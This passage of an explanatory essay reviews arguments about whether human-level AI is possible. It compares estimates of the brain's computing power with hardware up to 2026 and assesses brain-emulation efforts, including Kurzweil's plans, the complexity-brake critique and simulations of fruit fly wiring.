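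Chalmers has a different answer, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right. A human-level machine need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes. Human-level AI would then still be possible, but its arrival would be harder to predict, because faster digital computers would no longer bring it closer and nobody knows how to build the other kind of device.

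He gives a similar reply to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. A machine could instead use processes below the level of symbols, as neural networks do.

### Bodies, metabolism and energy

Some critics think intelligence needs a living body. Sarosiek argues that organisms interpret the world because they can be hurt and can die, so some things matter to them. In her view, technological systems manipulate signs without interpreting them, and so lack "intelligence in the human sense". Logan and Braga (2020), in *AI and the Singularity*, list emotion, purpose, curiosity, experience and humour among the parts of human intelligence that believers in the Singularity ignore. They conclude that AI by itself will never entirely replace human intelligence.

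These claims can be about the definition of intelligence or about what machines can do. If intelligence by definition includes caring about one's own survival, a machine that doesn't care lacks intelligence however well it performs. But if the critics mean that such a machine will fail at some kinds of work, people can test that prediction.

Logan and Braga give an example of such a failure. When gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars reached the Earth, the automated analysis raised an alert at only one of three detectors. A glitch had led the software to reject the signal at the second, and the source was in the third's blind spot. A scientist, Reed Essick, checked the second detector's data and found the signal. The case shows that this software needed a person to check it, but it doesn't show that no software could have done the checking.

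The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru have recently given the biological objection more detail, in a view they call "biological computationalism". In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they describe three ways in which brains differ from digital computers. Brains mix discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. Their levels of organisation cannot be separated, so a change in the "hardware" changes the computation. Their limited energy supply also shapes what they can represent and how they learn. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that in a brain "the algorithm is the substrate".

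*Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) goes further and describes the brain as consuming its own material as it computes, while silicon stays almost unchanged through years of use. Seth reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of "mortal computation", a term he credits to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Software can outlive any particular computer because engineers use energy for constant error correction, which makes every machine behave identically. Brains use very little energy, so they probably don't correct errors this way, and whatever they compute may be inseparable from the tissue that computes it.

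Even if all of this is right, an example in one of Seth's footnotes suggests that reasoning may not require such a system. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure chips for various functions. Some of the designs depended on the position of components relative to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. The computation in those chips was about as inseparable from its material as a computation can be. But this dependence came from how evolution had solved the problem, and an engineer could presumably have designed a conventional circuit for the same function. Natural evolution may have built brains in the same opportunistic way.

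Milinkovic and Aru grant that digital systems can become more capable, but doubt that greater capability would make them conscious or mind-like. They allow that new, nonbiological hardware might achieve this if it computed in a brain-like way. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* notes more generally that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function.

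*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) describes intelligence as "not strictly substrate-independent" because a logically valid algorithm can still waste energy on the wrong kind of hardware. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) likewise cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's argument that real information processing always needs energy and therefore depends on its material. This is a good reason to reject the idea that material makes no difference. But engineers with a power station can supply far more energy than an animal gets from food. Wasted energy could therefore make human-level machines late, expensive or few, but it does not make them impossible.

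Experiments could help determine whether brain activity can be separated from its fine biological detail. Seth describes new measures of how well a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without knowing its small-scale parts. In a properly working computer, the small-scale detail adds nothing to the prediction. If it added a great deal in brains, brain emulation would become much less promising, but other kinds of AI would not.

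### What machine performance can settle

If a critic claims that a task requires a body or a metabolism, a machine that does the task without either refutes the claim. Kurzweil notes that by 2024 AI systems, which have no metabolism, had passed bar exams and turned plain instructions into computer code. Each success supports the view that reasoning does not need living tissue. These successes provide little evidence about brain emulation, because the systems are not copies of brains. Failures are weaker evidence than successes, since a machine may fail for lack of better training or more computing power.

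A machine's performance cannot settle whether it understands or feels anything. Searle imagined a room that passes every test of output without understanding, and Chalmers points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter". Whether a machine is conscious would affect what reasoning it can do only if some kinds of reasoning required consciousness, which Seth considers possible. In that case, a proof that computers cannot be conscious would also show that they cannot do that reasoning. If a computer did it anyway, either the requirement or the proof would be wrong, but the result would not show which.

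The unsettled question of whether silicon can feel matters more to Kurzweil than to Good or Vinge, because he wants people to become partly machine. He has described information as the basis of consciousness. But if silicon can reason and cannot feel, the much larger nonbiological part of a merged mind could do nearly all of a person's thinking, and the person would experience only the small part that happened in the original brain.

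## How much computing power the brain's work requires

The second condition for the AI route is enough computing power to do what a brain does, at a price developers will pay. In 1998 the fastest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) did not expect anyone to use one to imitate a single person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

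Researchers estimate the computing power in three main ways. They can take a part of the brain whose job programs already do and scale up, count the signals that pass between neurons, or work out what a simulation would need at a chosen level of detail. The answers range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ computations per second. (10¹² is a 1 followed by 12 zeros, or a trillion, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten.)

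The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed these methods for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and consulted more than 30 experts. He counts floating point operations, which are arithmetic operations, such as addition and multiplication, on numbers stored in a standard format. Moravec counts computer instructions, and other authors count bits or "calculations". The differences between these units are probably small compared with the differences between the estimates.

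### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports on its own patch of the image. He treated their signals as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so the retina's work comes to

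1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, handled chess moves at a speed equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody has measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

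Carlsmith points out that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different levels of light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. He looked at two neural networks, from 2017 and 2019, that predict the signals retinal cells send. Scaled up to a whole retina, they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ computations per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Some of that gap may arise because predicting the cells' signals is harder than finding edges.

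The step from retina to brain is just as uncertain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Carlsmith's estimates for the brain range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on the retina model and the scaling factor. The retina also learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback loops. Moravec replied to a similar criticism that evolution had probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, in which case his method would overestimate the brain's computation.

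Kurzweil applied the method to other parts of the brain in 2005, and Carlsmith lists the results. A program that located sounds needed 10¹¹ calculations per second to do the work of perhaps a thousandth of the brain, which implies 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, implied 10¹⁵. These figures agree fairly well with Moravec's, but all of them assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing power for its size as the part that was imitated.

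### Counting synapses

The second method needs no program that imitates the brain. Neurons communicate mainly by brief electrical pulses called spikes. The estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes that reach each one per second, and then by the number of computations needed to represent the effect of one spike. Carlsmith uses these ranges:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
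| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Computations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Computations per second** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

A single computation might be enough because a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, which a program can represent as one addition. The allowance of 100 computations leaves room for how the effect changes over time, for learning, and for details neuroscientists may have missed.

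The assumed firing rate can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse and arrived at about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks this rate is much too high, partly because spikes use energy. He cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second from each neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With one signal per second instead of 100, Bostrom's estimate falls to 10¹⁵.

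How the program is written can matter even more. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives one spike per second, and each spike takes one computation to process. A program that does something only when a spike arrives needs 10¹⁴ computations per second. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With an update every millisecond and one computation per update, simulating the same brain takes 10¹⁷ computations per second, a thousand times as many.

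The program must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons, but the computation required depends on how complicated each one is. If each behaves like the simple units in artificial neural networks, the whole brain needs about 10¹³ computations per second for this. Using the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, would take about 10¹⁷. One group trained a neural network to imitate a very detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex, and using that network for every neuron would take about 10²¹. Carlsmith guesses that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than the brain's tasks require, though some of the experts he consulted took much higher figures seriously.

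### Choosing a level of detail

The third method estimates the computing power needed to emulate the brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made such estimates in 2008. By their estimates, a model that treats neurons in groups would need about 10¹⁵ computations per second, a network of individual spiking neurons about 10¹⁸, and a simulation of the random behaviour of single molecules about 10⁴³. Participants at a workshop on brain emulation, though not a random sample of neuroscientists, mostly expected the necessary level to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and the cell's chemical reactions. That range corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ computations per second.

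Kurzweil gives separate figures for doing the brain's work and for copying a brain in detail. In a talk for Edge, an online magazine, he put the brain at "20 million billion calculations per second", or 2 × 10¹⁶, by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each. In the same talk he gave 10²⁶ for ten billion human minds, which implies a rounded 10¹⁶ for each. His 2005 book gives a higher estimate of 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce an individual personality. According to Carlsmith, Kurzweil allows 1,000 calculations in this estimate for every spike at a synapse, to cover complex interactions in the branches through which a neuron receives its signals.

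Good's intelligence explosion does not require copying anyone's memories or character, so the lower figure is the relevant one. The higher figure matters for Kurzweil's hopes of preserving and extending particular people.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is a plausible range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10 per cent. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows which biological details affect what the brain can do. Researchers had mapped the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons by 1986, but as of 2020 they had not built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Some experts accept a simple model until somebody shows that it leaves out something important,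 while others assume that all the complexity matters until somebody shows that it doesn't.

Counting parts can easily give too high a number. Carlsmith applies the method to the V100, a computer chip made by Nvidia, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Somebody who did not understand the chip might count one computation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ computations per second. Its real capacity is about 10¹⁴, which is 200,000 times lower. Counting parts could overestimate the computing power brains need in the same way, although a model that left out something essential would give too low a number.

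Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information uses at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, or about 10²¹ ordinary computations on 8-bit numbers. The limit is not strict, because a system can in principle compute while erasing very little. Several of the experts nevertheless thought the true requirement was far below it.

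### The machines of 2020 to 2026

By 2020 computers had reached most of these figures. Carlsmith notes that a V100 cost around $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ computations per second, which equals Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec had predicted cheap machines of this power for the 2020s. He was roughly right about the date, but the chip cost ten times his target price. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10¹⁷, above the top of Carlsmith's range.

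Kurzweil's 2024 figure for a Google A3 "virtual machine" is 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would exceed even his estimate for a detailed simulation. A virtual machine is a share of a data centre's hardware that a customer rents as if it were one computer. However, Google's announcement, *Announcing A3 supercomputers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, purpose-built for AI* (Kim and Kleban, 2023), gives the same figure, "up to 26 exaFlops", for the whole A3 supercomputer. One virtual machine has eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The full system pools up to 26,000 of them from several facilities, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils A3 supercomputer VMs capable of scaling to 26,000 Nvidia H100*.

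Each chip therefore contributes about 10¹⁵ computations per second, and a virtual machine about 8 × 10¹⁵. The figure of 2.6 × 10¹⁹ is 3,250 times too high for one virtual machine. The correction barely affects the case for human-level reasoning, because 8 × 10¹⁵ is still eight times Carlsmith's central estimate and close to Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. It matters a great deal for detailed simulation, which would need more than a thousand of these machines working together.

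Hardware has become more powerful since then. Nvidia's B200, which data centres were installing in 2025, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ computations per second on 16-bit numbers. By the middle of that year Colossus, a cluster in Memphis built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 200,000 chips at least as powerful as the H100, which together could perform about 2 × 10²⁰ computations per second. The largest clusters of 2026 are bigger still and exceed every estimate Kurzweil gave for a single brain. On Carlsmith's central estimate, they have enough computing power for the work of hundreds of thousands of brains.

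A computer needs memory as well as speed to do the brain's work. Moravec allowed one byte of memory for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, which comes to 100 terabytes. An A3 virtual machine has 80 times the speed he thought a brain needed but only 2 terabytes of main memory, a fiftieth of his figure. A computer must also move data to its processors quickly enough to keep them busy. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so we cannot conclude from his numbers that any particular machine could do a brain's work.

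### Running a mind and training one

All these estimates are for running a mind that already exists. In machine learning, developers first have to train the system by running it many times and adjusting it after its mistakes. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ computations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

Suppose, for illustration, that a human-level system needed 10¹⁵ computations for each second of thought and a billion times as many, or 10²⁴, for its training. A single H100 would need about 32 years to train it, while Google's pool of 26,000 H100s could in principle finish in eleven hours. The real ratio might be much higher, since larger systems usually learn from more data, and training would take longer because no cluster works at full speed all the time. But the example shows why developers need enormous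 clusters for training even if one chip is fast enough to run the trained system.

Developers have to train a system only once, because they can copy the result. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, and Kurzweil thought a human-level machine might get a 20-year education in a few weeks or days. A cluster large enough to train a system could then run many copies of it, so other human-level machines would probably soon follow the first.

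### Twenty watts

The brain uses about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, the power of 35 brains. A large language model usually runs on several chips, and the eight in an A3 virtual machine can draw 5.6 kilowatts, the power of 280 brains. The chips normally serve many users at once, so each conversation uses only part of that power. At full load, the 26,000 chips in Google's pool would draw about 18 megawatts, the power of about 900,000 brains.

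Whether energy is a barrier depends on which estimate of the brain's work is right. The table's figures are based on H100 chips running at full speed and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. They exclude cooling and other equipment.

| Estimate for one brain | Computations per second | Chips | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | a tenth of one | 70 watts | less than 1 cent |
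| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 700 watts | 7 cents |
| Kurzweil, the brain's work | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 7 kilowatts | 70 cents |
| Carlsmith, top of range | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 70 kilowatts | $7 |
| Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 7 megawatts | $700 |
| Carlsmith, rough ceiling | 10²¹ | 1 million | 700 megawatts | $70,000 |

If the brain's work takes up to 10¹⁷ operations per second, the energy cost of running a machine mind compares well with a skilled worker's wage. At 10¹⁹, that cost would rule out most ordinary uses, though a government or a large company could still afford a few such minds. At 10²¹, one mind would need the output of a large power station, which would be impractical until chips become much more efficient.

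### What the hardware delivered

A single chip could do as many computations as a brain by 2020 according to Moravec's estimate, and by 2023 according to Carlsmith's central estimate. No machine could do all the intellectual work of a human by either date. Either these estimates are too low or something besides computing power was missing. The same chips can run far better AI models in 2026 than any that existed when Nvidia first sold the chips, so at least part of what was missing was software.

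This fits Kurzweil's view that software is the hard part. In his 2005 book, he calls computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient", according to AI Impacts' summary in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Carlsmith likewise warned that his estimates did not mean that AI as capable as the brain would arrive soon.

Cheap computing did, however, help researchers develop the software. Kurzweil recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, told him that adding layers would overcome its weaknesses. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing the idea. Networks with many layers became practical only in the 2010s, when researchers could afford enough computing power and training examples. The hardware threshold therefore matters more as a stage in making it affordable to search for a mind's software than as the point where a machine could run it.

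The computing requirement also affects how quickly anything would follow human-level AI. Vinge expected the first successful program to have computing power to spare. A pool like Google's could run 26,000 copies of a human-level program on the day it was finished if each copy needs 10¹⁵ computations per second, but only two if each needs 10¹⁹.

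## Building machine intelligence by copying the brain

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil writes that a machine needs not only computing power but also the right organisation and content, which he calls "the software of intelligence". He considers this software "even more critical" than the hardware, because even the computing capacity of a whole nation's brains would not automatically produce human abilities.

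Until then, most AI researchers had written software without copying how brains work. Chess programs, for example, searched enormous trees of moves and countermoves, whereas human players mostly recognise patterns. Kurzweil thought researchers worked this way because nobody had the tools to see a working brain in enough detail. He expected those tools within about twenty years and proposed copying the software of the human brain, the best available example of intelligence.

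### Kurzweil's plan

The plan has four steps:

1. Scan the brain closely enough to see how its neurons connect and behave.
2. Build a working model of each region and check it against experiments on real brains.
3. Work out from the models what each region computes, and drop the biological detail that makes no difference.
4. Run these methods on computers, improve them, and combine them with methods from the rest of AI research.

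The scanners of 2005 were far too coarse for the first step. Neither functional MRI nor magnetoencephalography could show individual neurons in a living brain. Functional MRI, which tracks oxygen in the blood, showed areas one to three millimetres across. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, could follow events lasting a millisecond but could locate them only to within about a centimetre.

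Kurzweil therefore relied on nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. He predicted that in the 2020s billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, record the important details of nearby neurons and transmit the data wirelessly. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006) he expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, only four years before his date for human-level AI. No such nanobots exist in 2026, and neuroscientists still study brains with electrodes, microscopes and scanners.

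He had better evidence for the modelling step, some of it from the two simulations he had used to estimate the brain's computing power. Researchers at the University of Texas built one, which simulated the cerebellum. They gave it a standard learning test, in which a tone sounds together with a puff of air to the eye. After some tuning, the simulation learned to close the eye at the tone alone, much as people and animals do. Deleting parts of the network had effects similar to those of brain damage in rabbits. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts wrote the other, which located sounds and could pick out one speaker from background noise. It reproduced what each region of the hearing system does to a signal but left out the individual neurons.

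Programs like Watts's suit Kurzweil's purpose well because they need much less computing power than a detailed simulation of a brain, and because engineers who know what a program computes can improve it. Copying a brain more exactly, as Chalmers pointed out, does not make the copy more intelligent than the original.

Kurzweil treats uploading, which means copying a particular person's mind, as a separate and harder project. In theory, someone could copy a brain in full detail without understanding it, but he thinks this is "unlikely to work" because nobody would know which details to keep. Both projects therefore depend on understanding the brain as well as scanning it.

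He bases his timetable on growth rates. He claims that the resolution of brain scanning, in both space and time, doubles every year, that databases of brain scans and models double about as often, and that working models follow closely behind the data. Twenty yearly doublings multiply a quantity by about a million. In his talk for Edge around 2001, he called it conservative to expect a complete map of the human brain and mathematical models of every region within 30 years.

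These growth rates alone are not enough to predict a date. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. Even if the data doubled every year, a prediction would still depend on how much data is enough and how quickly people can make sense of it.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the plan in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software, which people could get by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by duplicating brains, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

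Their main reason is what they call the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and have to expand their theories "in more and more complex ways", according to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*. Each advance in understanding therefore makes the next one harder. They thought this was especially true of the brain because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, as quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They also argued that breakthroughs come irregularly, so nobody can extrapolate them the way engineers extrapolate chip speeds.

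Duplicating a brain would still require understanding how it works. Allen and Greaves compare it to simulating a bird's flight, an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also uses. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy is not enough, because one also has to know how the parts work together.

AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves had not given enough evidence to settle the matter, and that settling it would require better measures of progress in brain science. Some measures now exist. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the summary of a technical report, estimates that the capacity to collect brain data has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, whereas doubling every year would mean growth of about a thousandfold per decade.

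The full report, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives a somewhat faster rate for recordings of brain activity. Its measure, which combines the number of neurons that researchers can record with how often they can sample each one, has increased about a hundredfold since 2008. Yearly doubling would have produced an increase of about 130,000-fold. The cost of tracing one neuron's connections fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm, in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, halving roughly every five years.

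Kurzweil was measuring scanner resolution and database size, so these figures do not test exactly what he claimed. But the gap seems much too large to come only from different definitions. Allen and Greaves were right about the pace. Brain data may well be growing exponentially, as Kurzweil said, but still far too slowly to meet his dates.

The claim that limited understanding slows brain emulation is harder to confirm. The best evidence is the worm whose nervous system researchers mapped in 1986. Kurzweil expected models to follow closely behind data, yet an essay for the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) concedes that sceptics can still point to the lack of a convincing digital worm. The essay also mentions the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with about €1 billion, and several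 of the original aims proved harder to reach than expected.

A shortage of data could explain these failures just as well. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly each one responds, and the 2025 summary identifies the main barrier as a lack of good experimental data, rather than algorithms or hardware. If so, better measurements could speed up understanding again, whereas a brake that grows stronger with every discovery would be expected to keep slowing it.

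### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied the following week in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book but apparently had not read it, since Allen's article cited only a 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments.

Kurzweil responds to the complexity brake by arguing that a system is often simpler to describe at a higher level. The physics of a single transistor takes complicated equations, but a few formulas can describe what a circuit that multiplies two numbers does, even though it contains hundreds of transistors. He says a pancreas is likewise easier to model than one of its cells, and he expects the same to be true of brain regions. If he is right, new discoveries about neurons would not make it harder to describe what a region does.

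This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the model must include every new detail, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Engineers design circuits so that the details of the transistors do not matter, whereas nobody designed the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question of which biological details an emulation needs "central" and "unresolved". Kurzweil's examples also come from parts of the brain that are relatively easy to study. He grants that the cerebellum is well understood partly because its wiring is uniform, and Watts's program starts at the ear, where researchers can control the input exactly.

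### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil also argues from the size of the genome that the brain's complexity is manageable. Human DNA contains about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, and he estimates that it would compress to 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the size of Microsoft Word. He estimates that an adult brain contains about a billion times as much information. The genome can be so small because it describes a pattern once and the growing brain repeats it. The basic wiring of the cerebellum, for example, occurs billions of times.

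By 2010 Kurzweil was using a figure of 50 million bytes and assigning half of it to the brain, which he equated with about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". He argued that genes specify a set of molecular tools and the conditions for using them, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein 184 amino acids long, which would come to about 12 bytes of code by Kurzweil's arithmetic. But what RHEB does depends on several other proteins, and biologists learned this by experiment because they could not infer it from the sequence.

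Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes that the two men therefore agree that researchers must study the brain itself. They disagree about whether a small genome means the brain is simple.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, argued that the genome does not contain all the information needed to build a brain, because the process it starts keeps adding information. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not show how much information went into the programs that run on it. A modeller also cannot simply repeat one standard module, because the large pyramidal neurons of the cortex share a general form but each has its own shape and connections,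 and the genome does not specify these differences.

Kurzweil had already accepted much of this. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he writes that the genome specifies processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves, and that the data on the brain's connections alone would be a million times larger than the genome. On that view, the small genome describes a newborn system that can learn, not what an adult knows.

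Kurzweil is right that this inherited description is short. A fertilised egg contains no other plan for a brain, so its genome and cellular machinery must hold the instructions for growing something that can learn language and mathematics. It is therefore hard to believe that any such system needs trillions of lines of separately designed code.

But the instructions are short only for a living cell, which supplies the chemistry that carries them out. A computer that followed the same instructions would have to simulate that chemistry, and simulating a brain molecule by molecule is far beyond any existing machine. An engineer could write different instructions that suit a computer, but the genome's length doesn't guarantee that they would be short. Even a short program can be very hard to find. The genome is evidence that the design of a learning system may be compact, but it is almost no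 evidence of when people will discover one. Myers therefore had the better case on timing, which was what mattered for the 2029 date.

He also went too far in writing that nobody could simulate a whole brain without knowing "in complete detail" how a protein like RHEB works. Recent simulations of flies leave out individual proteins altogether, and some of them behave in recognisably fly-like ways.

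### What a fly's wiring can do

To map an animal's neural wiring, researchers preserve its brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in *Nature*. The diagram shows about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

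In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before preserving the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in it while the mouse watched videos. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data combining structure and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare. But the cube is cut off from the rest of the brain and from the body, so nobody can test whether it would produce a mouse's behaviour.

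Researchers can run that test on a fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a wiring diagram that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It has 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. (Synapse counts vary with the animal and with the software that detects them.)

The model of each neuron is very simple. Incoming spikes push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if it reaches a threshold. The model uses the number of synapses between two neurons as a proxy for the strength of their connection. The network's settings came from an earlier model of the fly's brain rather than from training. That earlier model had predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of its predictions.

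The researchers put the network into a simulated fly's body and let it loose in nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 sources of odour. They compared it with several controls:

| What controlled the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| The measured wiring | 95% |
| The same neurons with their partners shuffled | 18% |
| The measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
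| A random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The original leg commands, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The shuffled network is the most informative control because each neuron kept its number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory effect. The large drop must therefore come from losing the particular pattern of wiring. This is good evidence that a wiring diagram contains a usable part of an animal's software, even when the neurons are modeled crudely.

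However, a fixed rule turned the firing of the network's leg neurons into steps, so the experiment does not show that the wiring can coordinate six legs. *The cyborg fly* (2026), in which a fly's wiring drives engineered actuators, reports that reflexes survive but coordination needs stand-ins. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) instead builds the fly's wiring into the design of a controller for its body. Minnick and colleagues note that such a controller learns its task. Its success is therefore harder to credit to the wiring, because the training may make up for whatever the wiring diagram lacks.

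Minnick and colleagues used an untrained network based on the fly's wiring diagram to test 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour. Only seven met the standard they had set in advance. The failures point to information missing from the diagram, such as electrical junctions, through which current passes directly between neurons. One of these junctions links the neuron that triggers a fly's escape to a motor neuron for take-off, and the signal did not get through until the researchers added the junction by hand.

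Some connections in the model also had the wrong strength. An odour normally activates 5 to 10 per cent of the neurons called Kenyon cells, which store associations with smells, but in the model it activated 68 per cent. The researchers got a realistic response by reducing the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of what the synapse counts implied. The error may come partly from the software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from its appearance, which labelled one important inhibitory neuron as excitatory.

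A wiring diagram does not record how synapses change with experience, so Minnick and colleagues had to take a learning rule from other research, in which dopamine weakens certain synapses. With this rule added, their simulated fly learned to turn away from an odour it had previously approached.

Zanichelli and colleagues list further gaps, including the brain's non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that alter the activity of whole circuits. As of 2025, no method could record every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so researchers had no complete record of activity to compare a model with, even for a worm or a fly.

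### From a fly to a human

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 620,000 times as many as a fly's brain, and about 30 million times its volume. The table shows what mapping the human brain's wiring would cost at today's price of about $100 per neuron and at $1 per neuron, which the 2025 summary projects for about 2030.

| Brain | Neurons | At $100 per neuron | At $1 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
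| Fruit fly | 139,000 | $14 million | $139,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

These figures are probably too low for mammals, whose neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Having people correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, so the total cost depends mainly on how much of that work AI can take over. The images of a mouse brain could fill about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, and those of a human brain about a thousand times as much.

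Computing power is a smaller problem. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a fly's wiring diagram of 166,700 neurons on a single chip. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters have run simulations approaching the size of the human brain, though with simplified neurons. They also report that memory and the links between chips now limit such work more than processing speed does. These simulations could not copy the wiring of a human brain, because nobody has a human wiring diagram.

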